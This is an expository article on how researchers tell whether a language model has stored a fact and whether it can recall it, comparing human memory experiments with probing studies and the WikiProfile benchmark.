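# Whether a language model knows a fact and whether it can retrieve it

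## Stored facts, recalled facts and the meanings of "know"

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It learns many facts this way, and people use it to answer questions about history, medicine, law or music. Some models can also search the web or read a document the user supplies. Without that help, the answer has to come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call information held in the weights *parametric knowledge*, and a question the model must answer from its weights alone a *closed-book question*.

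Models get many closed-book questions wrong, and a wrong answer alone does not reveal its cause. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*: "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The answer is Oasis. Suppose a model answers "The Stone Roses". Its training text may never have mentioned the concert, or may have mentioned it too rarely for the weights to store the fact. Or the weights may store the fact, but this question fails to retrieve it. For example, a model may name the Boardwalk when asked where Oasis first played, yet fail when the question is reversed. The computation may also favour Oasis while the procedure that selects the words outputs another answer. Or the model may misread the question, taking "the Boardwalk" for a different venue.

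A fact missing from the weights and a fact the model fails to retrieve count as the same error in an accuracy score, but the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more training text or a larger model. When the fact is in the weights but the question fails to elicit it, Calderon and colleagues point to the later stages of training, which often improve how a model uses what it already holds. A fact counts as *stored*, or *encoded*, if at least one valid test elicits it. *Recall* means producing a stored fact in answer to a query that does not contain it, and a *recall failure* is a wrong answer about a fact that other evidence shows to be stored. In deliberate withholding, by contrast, the model can produce the fact, but its training or instructions lead it to refuse or to answer falsely.

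### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the question into tokens and turns each into a list of numbers, and the network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list by drawing in information from earlier tokens and doing further calculation on the token itself. The list for one token at one layer is called a *hidden state*. The model uses the last token's final hidden state to estimate the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

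The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the question and the earlier tokens of the answer in view:

P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

How the software picks each token can change the answer. Under *greedy decoding* it always takes the most probable next token. Under *sampling* it draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after the Boardwalk question the token "Oasis" has a probability of 0.30 and the token "The" has 0.40, because several bands that fit have names beginning that way. If "Stone Roses" then follows "The" with a probability of 0.40, "The Stone Roses" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16, and Oasis is nearly twice as likely. Greedy decoding still picks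 "The" at the first step and ends at the wrong band. Sampling would give Oasis on about three runs in ten. For this reason Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, doubt that any single generated answer can establish what a model knows.

A language model does not look facts up in a table. It uses the same weights to answer questions about bands and about chemistry, and there is no accepted way to tell from those weights whether the Boardwalk concert is stored in them. Researchers have looked for parts of a network that serve memorisation, but when Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed that work in *Defining Knowledge*, they knew of nobody who had identified components that hold knowledge as such. Calderon and colleagues still treat it as an open question how reliably methods that look inside a model show that it has stored a fact. Researchers therefore have to infer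 what a model has stored from its answers or from measurements of its internal states.

### Availability and accessibility in human memory

Psychologists met the same problem with people. Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, called information *available* if it is in memory and *accessible* if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test. To separate the two, they played recorded word lists to high-school students around Toronto and analysed the results of 929 of them. The lists had 12, 24 or 48 words, and each word or small group of words followed the name of its category, as in "weapons: bomb, cannon". The students had to remember only the words, not the category names. At the recall test, half of each class received a booklet listing the category names, and the other half received blank numbered lines.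 No student knew in advance how the test would run.

Students with the printed categories recalled more words from all nine lists, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. It was largest for the list of 48 words from 48 different categories, where the cues added 19.8 words, a gain of 126%. Both halves of the class had been treated the same until the test, so they must have held the same information in memory on average, and the extra words were available in the uncued students' memories too.

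Guessing, such as writing "bomb" after seeing "weapons", explains little of the cued students' advantage. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated its effect from published norms for the words people come up with when they hear a category name. In the list with the smallest significant difference, the cued students wrote down 3.1 more words each than the uncued ones. Guessing would have produced about 0.16 correct words per student, and the actual gain in correct words was more than ten times that. The category names helped by leading students to categories they would otherwise have missed entirely. In lists with more than one word per category, students who recalled at least one word from a category recalled on average 2.32 of its words, whether or not they had the printed names. Some words may well have decayed from memory, but Tulving and Pearlstone claimed that a failure to recall cannot show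 which ones.

A single test is a poor guide to what someone has stored in memory, even when the cue stays the same. Koriat (2000) describes an experiment in which Tulving had people study a list of words and then tested their recall three times in a row. Only about half the words were recalled every time.

Thomson and Tulving (1970), in *Associative Encoding and Retrieval*, found that a weakly related cue can work better than a strongly related one if it was present during study. Some students learned target words such as BLACK next to weakly related words such as "train". On the first two lists, the weak words returned at the test, and students recalled about 18 of 24 targets. The experimenters then switched without warning to strongly related cues such as "white", and recall fell to about 5.5 words, no better than the 7.1 that a comparable group recalled with no cue. For students who had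 studied the targets alone, the same strong cues raised recall from about 11 words to more than 16. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, strong cues gave some help even after study with weak ones, and Thomson and Tulving suspected that some students had ignored the weak words while studying.

Tulving and Thomson stated the idea in its general form in 1973 and called it *encoding specificity*. The review *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall* explains that a cue is effective only to the extent that its information is also part of the memory formed during learning.

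The principle implies that people can sometimes recall an answer that they fail to recognize, even though *recognition*, which means picking out or endorsing the right answer when it is shown, is usually easier than recall. Muter (1978), in *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory*, asked 54 people to mark the famous surnames in a list and then to supply the same surnames from descriptions. They had failed to mark 53.4% of the names that they later recalled. In a second experiment, Muter (1984), in *Recognition and Recall of Words with a Single Meaning*, found this failure in about a third of recalled names when they were common ones like Cooper, but in only 1.4% when they were unique ones like Kierkegaard. One explanation is that "Cooper" on its own may call to mind some other Cooper, while "author of The Last of the Mohicans, James Fenimore" identifies the right one.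 A failed recognition test is therefore weak evidence that a fact is absent, particularly where names are ambiguous.

The most familiar case of an inaccessible memory is the *tip-of-the-tongue state*, in which a person cannot produce a word but feels sure of knowing it and expects it to come. *A Review of the Tip-of-the-Tongue Experience* (Brown, 1991) reports that people have such states about once a week and find the word during about half of them. Roger Brown and David McNeill first deliberately induced these states in 1966. For *The “Tip of the Tongue” Phenomenon*, they read definitions of 49 rare words, such as "sampan" and "nepotism", to 56 students, who reported 360 such states. In 233 of them, the student later recognised the defined word as the one they had been seeking or recalled a different word they had been seeking. In those cases, students guessed the first letter correctly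 57% of the time before the word came.

That figure has held up less well than the rest of the study. Brown and McNeill compared it with the words of similar meaning that came to students' minds during the search, only 8% of which began with the right letter. But they collected no first-letter guesses from students who were not in the tip-of-the-tongue state, so they could not show that people in the state do better than people outside it. Koriat and Lieblich (1974) made this second comparison in *What does a person in a "TOT" state know that a person* … and found that people could detect some features of a word even after saying they did not know it. Cleary and Schwartz (2025), in *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, describe more recent work in which people in the state made more guesses about the missing word, but the share that were correct was no higher.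 Brown and McNeill's rule of evidence has lasted better. They counted a person as having known the word if the person later recalled or recognised it without having learned anything new in between. Researchers who look for stored facts in language models rely on much the same rule.

### Where the comparison may mislead

Tulving and Pearlstone had played every word to every student, so they could reasonably assume that each word registered for at least a moment. Researchers outside the companies that build the leading models cannot inspect the training text, and a sentence that appears in it may still leave no usable trace. For models, researchers therefore have to establish that a fact was stored, which the list experiments could more or less take for granted.

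Cues are also riskier when testing a model than when testing a student. A student who reads "weapons" has a modest chance of guessing "bomb", but a model given a paragraph about a Manchester band with two quarrelling brothers can work out "Oasis" from other facts, even if its weights store nothing about the Boardwalk. Calderon and colleagues therefore switch off *thinking*, the text that a model generates before its final answer, whenever they test for storage, because the model could otherwise infer an answer it hasn't stored.

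They also liken the facts that a model recalls only with thinking to words on the tip of the tongue. In both cases, extra effort turns a failure to recall into a success. But Cleary and Schwartz define the tip-of-the-tongue state as a feeling, so a failure to recall without that feeling doesn't qualify. A model's eventual success doesn't require that feeling. If the model writes that it almost has the answer, that statement is also generated text, and its value as evidence depends on how often the right answer follows.

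Models are easier to test repeatedly than people, because ordinary questioning doesn't change a model's weights. Tulving and Pearlstone gave every student a second test but chose not to analyse it closely, because the first might have changed what was in memory. A researcher can ask the same model a thousand differently worded questions, each in a fresh conversation, without earlier questions affecting later answers.

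### What it means to say that a model knows

Even with perfect data, researchers could disagree about whether a model knows a fact, since they use the word in several senses. Fierro and colleagues trace much of current practice to a test from 2019, which credits a model with a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". As they note, a model may put Berlin there and still put Hamburg after "The city which is the capital of Germany is called". They turned to philosophy for firmer ground and worked out what five definitions of knowledge would demand of a model:

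- *True belief.* The statement is true, and the model gives it high confidence compared with the alternatives. It must also accept whatever follows from the statement and nothing that contradicts it.
- *Justified true belief.* The consistency requirement goes, and the model needs a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training text that states the fact.
- *Knowledge as a basic notion*, which no other concept explains. For a model this would mean that the statement sits in some kind of knowledge bank.
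- *Intellectual virtue.* The model arrives at a true belief because the process behind it aims at truth, which rules out lucky guesses.
- *Predictive use.* The belief is true and leads to mostly correct conclusions on related matters.

They tried the definitions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, using the statement that platypuses are mammals. The model affirmed the statement, but it also answered that platypuses lay eggs and that mammals do not, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. The model therefore does not know the fact by the first definition. It does by the second, because it correctly explained why platypuses count as mammals when asked to reason step by step. It also knows the fact by the fifth, because "mammals do not lay eggs" is nearly always true.

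Only the knowledge-bank definition mentions storage directly, and it is the only one that nobody has a test for. Fierro and colleagues advise against its crude version, in which a model knows whatever it states. The virtue definition comes close to the difference between recalling and guessing, but applying it would require a reliable way to tell the two processes apart inside the network. In a survey of 105 people by the same researchers, the virtue definition was the most popular with philosophers and among the most popular with computer scientists. Asked whether language models currently know anything, 54% of the philosophers said no and 11% said yes, while 31% of the computer scientists said no and 34% said yes.

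Experimenters mostly use plainer definitions of "know", and an invented fact shows how much these can differ. Suppose a model's training text contained the sentence "The Pellworth Bridge opened in 1931 to a design by Agnes Tarrow." The model answers "Thomas Telford" when asked "Who designed the Pellworth Bridge?", but "Agnes Tarrow" when told to "name the designer of the Pellworth Bridge". It also gives her name when asked to continue the original sentence from "by". When asked which bridge Tarrow designed, it names a different one. For the first question, the model gives Telford a probability of 0.30, Tarrow 0.20, and three other engineers 0.05 each.

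| "The model knows who designed the bridge" means | Verdict |
|---|---|
| It answers one chosen question correctly | No with the first wording, yes with the second |
| It answers every equivalent question correctly | No |
| It answers some question correctly | Yes |
| It ranks the right answer above wrong ones | In part: Tarrow beats three of the four wrong names |

Benchmarks usually use the first meaning, and the result then depends on how the tester words the question. To use the second, the tester must decide which questions count as equivalent. Calderon and colleagues include both the *direct question*, which asks for the item that came later in the source text (Tarrow), and the *reverse question*, which asks for the one that came first (the bridge). Gekhman and colleagues favour the ranking definition, which they apply only to rewordings of the direct question. They score a model by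 the share of pairs of right and wrong answers that it ranks in the correct order. This score gives partial credit, which suits the Tarrow case well, but it depends on which wrong answers the tester thinks to include, so the same model would get full marks if the tester left out Telford.

Calderon and colleagues use the second and third meanings side by side. A model *encodes* a fact if it succeeds on at least one task that restores the original context, and *knows* it if it succeeds on every question in a varied set. They use this distinction to build five profiles of facts. By these definitions, the model in the example has stored the fact that Tarrow designed the bridge but cannot reliably recall it. The weaker meaning can wrongly credit a model with a stored fact, because with enough hints a model will produce almost any name. If the broken-off sentence had also described the designer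 as a Miss T. whose first name was that of a Roman martyr, "Agnes Tarrow" would be much poorer evidence that the weights held anything about the bridge.

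## Changing the wording and the surrounding text

A model that fails to state a fact in response to one question may state it when asked differently. Researchers test this by varying the *prompt*, the text they give the model, while asking for the same fact.

### One fact, many sentences

LAMA, the test behind the "capital of Germany" example, uses sentences with a word missing. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). They broke each fact into a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth, Florence. They wrote one template per relation by hand ("[subject] was born in [blank]") and had the model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. They counted the model as knowing a fact if it ranked the right word first.

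BERT, an early language model that predicts a missing word from the text on both sides of it, performed best. Its larger version ranked the right word first for 32.3% of some 34,000 facts covering 41 relations. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would have scored 22.0%. The right word was among the model's top ten for about 60% of the facts, so many of the misses were close. For example, the model rated Rome slightly more likely than Florence, the correct answer, as the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti.

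Petroni and colleagues noticed that other templates worked better for some relations, and they described their scores as a lower bound on what the models knew. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) developed this argument in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* A model that learned a fact from "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii" may fail to retrieve it when prompted with "Barack Obama was born in". The failure shows only that this prompt did not work. Lucky guesses aside, the share of facts that one prompt elicits is therefore at most the share that the weights store. Thomson and Tulving's students had the same difficulty when the cues differed from those they had studied.

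To raise the bound, Jiang and colleagues generated new prompts in two ways. They searched Wikipedia for sentences containing both the subject and the object of a known fact and kept the words that linked them. They also translated existing prompts into German and back to get paraphrases. They chose among the candidates by accuracy on a separate set of facts. With the smaller BERT, accuracy rose from 31.1% with the handwritten prompts to 34.1% with the best single prompt for each relation and 39.6% with a weighted combination. The corresponding figures for the larger version were 32.3%, 39.4% and 43.9%.

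Some very small edits helped. Changing "plays in [blank] position" to "plays at [blank] position" raised accuracy on that relation by 23.2 percentage points. BERT's prediction for the maker of the software DirectX was Intel after "is developed by" and Microsoft, the correct answer, after "is created by". When Jiang and colleagues counted a fact as known if any of their prompts elicited it, the smaller BERT scored 52.6%.

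*Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) introduced ParaRel, a more careful set of paraphrases with 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations. Experts wrote or checked the patterns by hand. The paper defines *consistency* as the share of all pairs of patterns for a fact in which the model gives the same answer to both. If a model answers Amsterdam for three of four patterns and Madagascar for the fourth, three of the six pairs agree, so consistency is 50%.

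The most consistent model, the larger BERT, scored 61.1%, even though it chose only among the possible answers for each relation. It completed "Adriaan Pauw was born in" correctly with Amsterdam, but "Adriaan Pauw is native to" with Madagascar. Consistency alone is weak evidence of knowledge, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly consistent. The accuracy figures are more useful. The larger BERT answered correctly under at least one pattern for 65.7% of facts, under LAMA's original pattern for 48.1%, and under every pattern for 29.5%. So for more than a third of the facts, whether it answered correctly depended on the wording.

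Elazar and colleagues also trained the smaller BERT to give matching answers across paraphrases, using facts from only three relations. On 25 other relations, the share of facts it got right under every pattern rose from 27.3% to 33.2%. The training had not taught the model those facts, which suggests that it already knew some of the facts it had earlier failed to retrieve.

BERT is tiny by current standards, and its sensitivity to wording may not carry over to newer models. Calderon and colleagues tested recent models on WikiProfile, which a later section describes, and found no clear effect of phrasing. Wording still matters for other kinds of tasks. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) reports that, in tests of five models on 120 tasks, specific linguistic changes to the prompt, such as different word forms, often improved performance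 significantly. But those tasks include summarisation and dialogue, where a better prompt may help a model follow the instruction without helping it recall anything.

### Prompts that teach the answers

Searching for better prompts is a flawed test of what a model stores, because a prompt chosen or tuned on example facts can encode which answers are common. A higher score then need not mean better access to the weights. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021) tested for this in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*. Their own tuning method replaces the words of a prompt with lists of numbers and adjusts them to make the right answers to the training facts as probable as possible. It raised the smaller BERT's LAMA score to 48.6%.

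As a control, they tuned prompts the same way for a network with BERT's design but random weights. This network had learned nothing, so any correct answers had to come from the tuning. The tuned prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by steering the network to the most common answer for the relation. A basic classifier that used only the training facts and the words in each subject's name got 24.6% of LAMA right. It could learn, for example, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe and that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

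Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into the facts that this classifier or a retrained random network could predict and the facts that neither could. The table gives the smaller BERT's accuracy on each part. AutoPrompt is an earlier method that searches for effective strings of words, many of which make no sense to a reader.

| Prompts | Predictable facts | Remaining facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5% | 24.3% |
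| Jiang and colleagues' prompts | 47.0% | 25.6% |
| AutoPrompt | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| Zhong and colleagues' tuned prompts | 75.6% | 33.0% |

Most of the improvement from the earlier methods came on facts that could be predicted from the training examples. The tuned prompts also gained 8.7 points on the remaining facts, which is better evidence that they retrieved stored information. Zhong and colleagues caution that even these facts may be predictable in ways their controls missed.

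Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) were more sceptical in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* They built a second test that used LAMA's relations but made every answer equally common. The larger BERT's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 16.5%, and it still favoured the answers that are common in LAMA. When they tested where people had worked, the prompt "was born in" got 40.3% correct, against 11.0% for "used to work in". A prompt with the wrong meaning can hardly be retrieving the right fact. It scored well because the cities it brought up happened to match the answer list.

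Cao and colleagues conclude that better prompts merely fit the test better, but one of their examples suggests that a prompt can also score badly because its grammar doesn't fit the expected answers. For citizenship, the handwritten template "[subject] is [blank] citizen" scored zero. The blank needs an adjective such as "Norwegian", but the answer list contains country names, so the template would probably have failed however much the model had stored. A tester should therefore check that a prompt means the right thing and allows the right form of answer before counting its successes or failures.

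### Text around the question

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the text before it. The effect of helpful text is hard to interpret, since Cao and colleagues found that added passages improved BERT's answers mainly when they contained the answer or let the model reconstruct it. Unhelpful text avoids this problem. For example, *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) describes putting a wrong word and a question mark, such as "Talk?", before a LAMA sentence. A review, *Relational World Knowledge Representation in Contextual Language Models* (2021), reports that BERT's accuracy dropped sharply when researchers added irrelevant statements, but that further training on facts made models much more robust to such changes.

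Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to larger models in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*. They first looked for facts that each model answered reliably. After three sample questions with correct answers, the model answered each test question once by greedy decoding and five times by sampling. If all six answers were right, they counted the fact as known, and if all six were wrong, as unknown. They set aside the cases in between, about 5% in a trial run. They then put different text before the known questions:

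- *Truthful:* an instruction to give accurate, factual answers.
- *Persona:* a request for help in the voice of a particular kind of user, such as a nervous grandmother.
- *Alice and Bob:* a story, with typing errors, about a weaker student who only needs to pass a hard test.
- *Snowballing:* three other questions with wrong answers.

The table shows how often the models then got a known fact wrong. The ranges cover three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Mistral) on two sets of general-knowledge questions.

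| Text before the question | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 4.0–5.3% | 8.2–11.9% |
| Persona | 4.1–5.9% | 9.0–12.6% |
| Alice and Bob | 4.2–6.4% | 9.0–13.9% |
| Snowballing | 10.6–18.3% | 15.7–23.5% |

The models made errors even when told to be accurate. For example, Llama changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox. After seeing the wrong sample answers, Gemma changed its answer for Solomon's mother from Bathsheba to Mary. Among facts that two models both knew, the sets they got wrong overlapped by only 10% to 36%, so the errors were not simply due to some questions being hard.

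These rates do not isolate the effect of the added text's content. The truthful and persona prompts included one sample question instead of the original prompt's three, and that change alone may have altered some answers. In a check of the sorting procedure, agreement on which facts were known fell to about 80% when the sample questions were removed. The scoring also looked for the exact answer within the first five tokens, so a correct answer in a longer sentence could count as an error.

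Simhi and colleagues then added an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text". This instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on known facts, but at most 3.2% of the errors on unknown facts. It contains none of the answers, so the recovered facts must already have been available to the model. The researchers also cite earlier work in which persuasion, long conversations and assigned personas changed a model's answers.

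Added text can also help a model retrieve something that the prompt alone does not. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026) tested this with memorised passages instead of facts in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*. They took about 50,000 passages from a public collection of web text, gave three open models the opening of each, and calculated the probability of the next 32 tokens. They repeated the calculation after adding the most closely related document from a separate collection, and again with the least related one. They counted a passage as extractable if its continuation had a probability above about one in ten million. A continuation near that threshold would rarely appear in ordinary use, but someone who can sample millions of times could recover it.

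With openings of 32 tokens, Llama 3 had 116 extractable passages without added text and 95 with a related document. The reported overlap implies that 88 passages were extractable in both cases, so the document removed 28 and added 7. With openings of 128 tokens, adding the document raised the count from 659 to 672, with 24 passages removed and 37 added. Most of the passages that changed were already near the threshold. Formatting had a larger effect than any document. Far less text was extractable when the opening appeared as a user's message and the continuation as the assistant's reply.

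One of the added passages was the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn". Given only the first part of the poem, the model assigned the next lines a probability of about six in ten billion. When the poem followed a retrieved text that included a discussion of words for someone who loves silence, the probability rose to about 1.5 in ten thousand. Unless the retrieved text itself contained the lines, the model must have stored them. Other examples are weaker evidence. One passage that became extractable is a gamer's post that repeats itself. Its opening already contains the "memorised" continuation, so a model could copy it without having seen the post in training.

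### How much a success or a failure proves

One success under a valid wording is good evidence that the model has stored the fact, but trying many wordings makes a lucky guess more likely. If a model had a 20% chance of guessing right each time, and its guesses were independent, nine wordings would produce at least one correct answer 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹). Guesses under similar wordings tend to agree, so the true figure would be lower, but the "any prompt" scores for BERT surely include some lucky guesses.

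Failure under many wordings is weaker evidence. The larger BERT never got a third of the facts right, and Elazar and colleagues took this as a sign that much of this information was not stored. That inference is reasonable, and it gets stronger as the wordings become more varied. But ParaRel's patterns are all short English statements with the object missing. They leave out reverse questions and other languages, and they may not match the forms of request in which a model learned to produce a fact. A test that used only the opening of the Keats passage would have failed to retrieve it, and few testers would think to put a discussion of silence before the opening.

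## Testing storage and recall separately for the same fact

Every rewording of a question tests storage and recall together, so if a model fails all the versions, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the fact or failed to recall it. Calderon and colleagues therefore wrote separate tasks for storage and recall and applied both to the same facts. Their benchmark, WikiProfile, contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten tasks for each. They tested 13 models, from Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 1B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with thinking on and off. They collected eight responses per task in each setting, about 4.5 million in total.

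### Ten tasks for one fact

One of the facts comes from the page on Love and Money, a Scottish band formed by the bassist Bobby Paterson and three former members of another band, Friends Again. Love and Money appears on the page before Paterson, so the answer to a direct question is Paterson and the answer to a reverse question is Love and Money.

Two of the ten tasks test storage by giving the model the page's own text. In one, the text breaks off after "along with bassist" and the model has to continue it. In the other, a question asking for the bassist's name follows the text. The second task is there because a chat model may continue the sentence sensibly without naming Paterson.

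Four more tasks test recall by asking two direct and two reverse questions without providing the page's text. In each pair, one question stays close to the page's wording and the other is phrased as a user would type it. The last four tasks test recognition by repeating these questions with four answer options each.

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares each response with the right answer. The grade of a question q is the share of correct responses among those that are clearly right or wrong:

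g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect)

Three correct responses, one incorrect response and four that are too vague to judge give a grade of 3/4, or 0.75. With these grades, the definitions of encoding and knowing from the first section become exact rules:

- The model *encodes* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on at least one of the two storage tasks, with thinking off.
- The model *knows* the fact if g(q) is above 0.5 on all four direct and reverse questions. Calderon and colleagues apply this rule once with thinking off and once with it on.

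Grading seems to add little error. A second grader built on GPT-5 agreed with the first on 98.2% of 4,160 responses, and eight responses per task are enough to estimate the share of facts passed to within about half a percentage point. Flawed questions are a bigger worry, because one bad question out of four makes a fact count as unknown. Calderon and colleagues manually checked the 237 facts where four strong models all failed the same question, and removed 43. In a sample of 50 facts that three of the four models got wrong, they found three more errors. A few of the apparent recall failures are therefore probably due to faults in the benchmark.

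### Guessing from the page's text

The storage tasks give the model at least 30 words of text, which could work as hints. Switching off thinking limits this risk, and Calderon and colleagues also tried to keep guessable facts out of the benchmark. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro go through the opening paragraphs of 10,000 Wikipedia pages and pick out names, dates and other items that a reader could not fill in without knowing the fact. Its instructions gave "South Africa" as a bad choice after "Airlink is based in Johannesburg", since a reader can infer the country from the city without having heard of the airline.

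This step produced 33,709 candidates. Gemini then checked each one three more times. Two checks, one with the answer visible and one without, tested whether the text allowed only one answer. The third tested whether the answer was hard to guess. Only 12,031 candidates passed.

The checks conflict, because text that narrows the answer to one possibility also makes the answer easier to guess. One example that the instructions present as suitable describes an American novelist who had won the National Book Award for Fiction, and breaks off after saying that a later book was a finalist "for the 2003". A model that had never come across the book might well guess the answer, the Pulitzer Prize for Fiction. The researchers kept the documents used for the examples out of the benchmark, but the examples show what the filter was told to accept.

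Gemma 3 1B writes fluent English but passed a storage task for only 14.3% of the facts, so fluency alone is not enough to guess most of the answers from the texts. Larger models store more information about prizes, record charts and football leagues, and will guess better. The storage figures for the strongest models are therefore probably somewhat too high, more so for answers like a prize than for a bassist's name.

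### Five profiles

The two rules together sort every fact into one of five profiles. The table illustrates each profile with invented scores for the Love and Money fact. Each score is the number of correct responses out of eight, and a task needs at least five to pass. Only the better of the two storage scores matters because one pass is enough, but all four questions must pass, so the lowest of their scores decides the result.

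| Profile | Better storage task | Worst question, thinking off | Worst question, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Recall with thinking | 7 | 2 | 6 |
| Recall failure | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Inference without encoding | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Encoding failure | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the second row, the model might name Paterson every time it is asked for the bassist, but name the band in only two of eight responses to one of the reverse questions. Thinking raises that to six. In the third row, thinking doesn't help enough, and the fact counts as a recall failure even though the model may answer both direct questions perfectly.

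In the fourth row, the model fails both storage tasks but answers all four questions once it can think. It may have worked out the answer from other facts about Glasgow bands, or the storage tasks may have missed a fact that the weights hold. In a sixth possible combination, the model fails both storage tasks but answers all four questions without thinking. This accounted for less than 0.5% of cases, and Calderon and colleagues left it out as probable noise.

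### How much the models stored and recalled

The next table shows the share of facts in each profile for seven of the 13 models. Inference without encoding accounts for the remaining facts, less than 1% in all seven.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2% | 13.0% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.7% | 28.9% | 3.6% | 10.4% |
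| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 32.8% | 7.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1% | 31.6% | 8.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1% | 19.6% | 10.3% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5 | 4.0% | 12.2% | 21.5% | 61.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6% | 10.9% | 14.9% | 72.2% |

By these measures, GPT-5 had stored 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having stored them, and Gemini 3 Pro 26%. With thinking, these figures fell to 12% and 11%. Recall failures then made up about three quarters of the facts that GPT-5 missed and nearly nine tenths of those that Gemini 3 Pro missed. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recalling facts, rather than storing them, is now the main obstacle for such models.

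The researchers also conclude that making a model larger improves storage more than recall. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% of facts, while recall failures rise from 13% to about 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, so recall failures can rise simply because the model stores more. The share of stored facts that a model recalls directly increases with each step in size, from 6% to 24%, 37% and 47%. For Gemini 3 Pro it is 74%. On this measure, larger models are much better at recall too, so the claim that scaling does little for recall looks too strong.

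### An easy rule and a hard rule

A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds in at least one of two attempts, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds in all four. This difference would produce a gap even if recall were no harder than completing the page's text. Suppose a model passes each task with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. It would have 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts stored and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. The real figures for Gemini 3 Pro are similar, at 98% and 72%.

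The artificial gap is smaller on real tasks than it would be on independent ones, because a model that answers one wording of a question will usually answer the other. The difference in strictness is also reasonable, since a single success can show storage, but someone who knows a fact should be able to answer any fair question about it. Still, part of the gap between 98% and 72% comes from the definitions, and the two totals don't show how large that part is.

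The cleanest check would compare the storage task that ends in a question with the direct question it is based on. Both ask for the same thing in nearly the same words, but only the storage task includes the page's text. Calderon and colleagues calculated the share of facts that passed each of these tasks while working out how many responses they needed, but they published only how much the shares varied between samples. The paper has no table of scores for the ten tasks.

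With thinking off, GPT-5 recalled 83.0% of its stored facts when asked direct questions and 74.0% when asked reverse ones. In both directions, a fact counted as recalled only if the model answered both wordings of the question correctly, so the strictness of this rule cannot explain the difference. It could explain part of the 17% that GPT-5 failed to recall on direct questions. But failures on two wordings of one question are unlikely to be independent, so some of those recall failures are probably real.

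Together with the table above, these figures give a rough idea of how the failures overlap. GPT-5 failed in both directions for only about 8% of the facts it had stored. It failed only on the reverse questions for about 18%, and only on the direct ones for about 9%. The 34% figure therefore depends heavily on requiring correct answers in both directions. With direct questions alone, the failure rate would be about 17%.

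When Calderon and colleagues raised the passing grade from 0.5 to 0.99, so that every gradable response to a task had to be correct, the strongest models still encoded nearly all the facts. The high storage figures therefore do not come from tasks that were only just passed. The researchers also compared the wording close to the page with the conversational wording in 104 statistical tests, covering all 13 models with thinking on and off. None showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests, so neither wording is harder on average. A particular fact may still pass under one wording and fail under the other, and a single failure is enough to fail the all-four rule.

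### Rare facts

Models do worse on facts that few people write or read about. According to Calderon and colleagues, earlier researchers, including Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues in 2023, generally took this as a sign that the models lacked the capacity to store such facts. The next table uses WikiProfile to examine this more directly, comparing facts from the most visited fifth of the pages with facts from the least visited fifth. The recall figures cover stored facts only, with thinking off.

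| Model | Stored, popular pages | Stored, rare pages | Recalled, popular pages | Recalled, rare pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1% | 91.8% | 78.7% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5 | 98.4% | 90.7% | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 94.5% | 84.7% | 63.3% |

The gap in recall is three to four times as large as the gap in storage. GPT-5 had failed to store about 9 of every 100 facts from rare pages, and it had stored about 43 others that it could not directly recall. Calderon and colleagues argue that most of these models' errors on these facts are failures of recall, and the figures support them.

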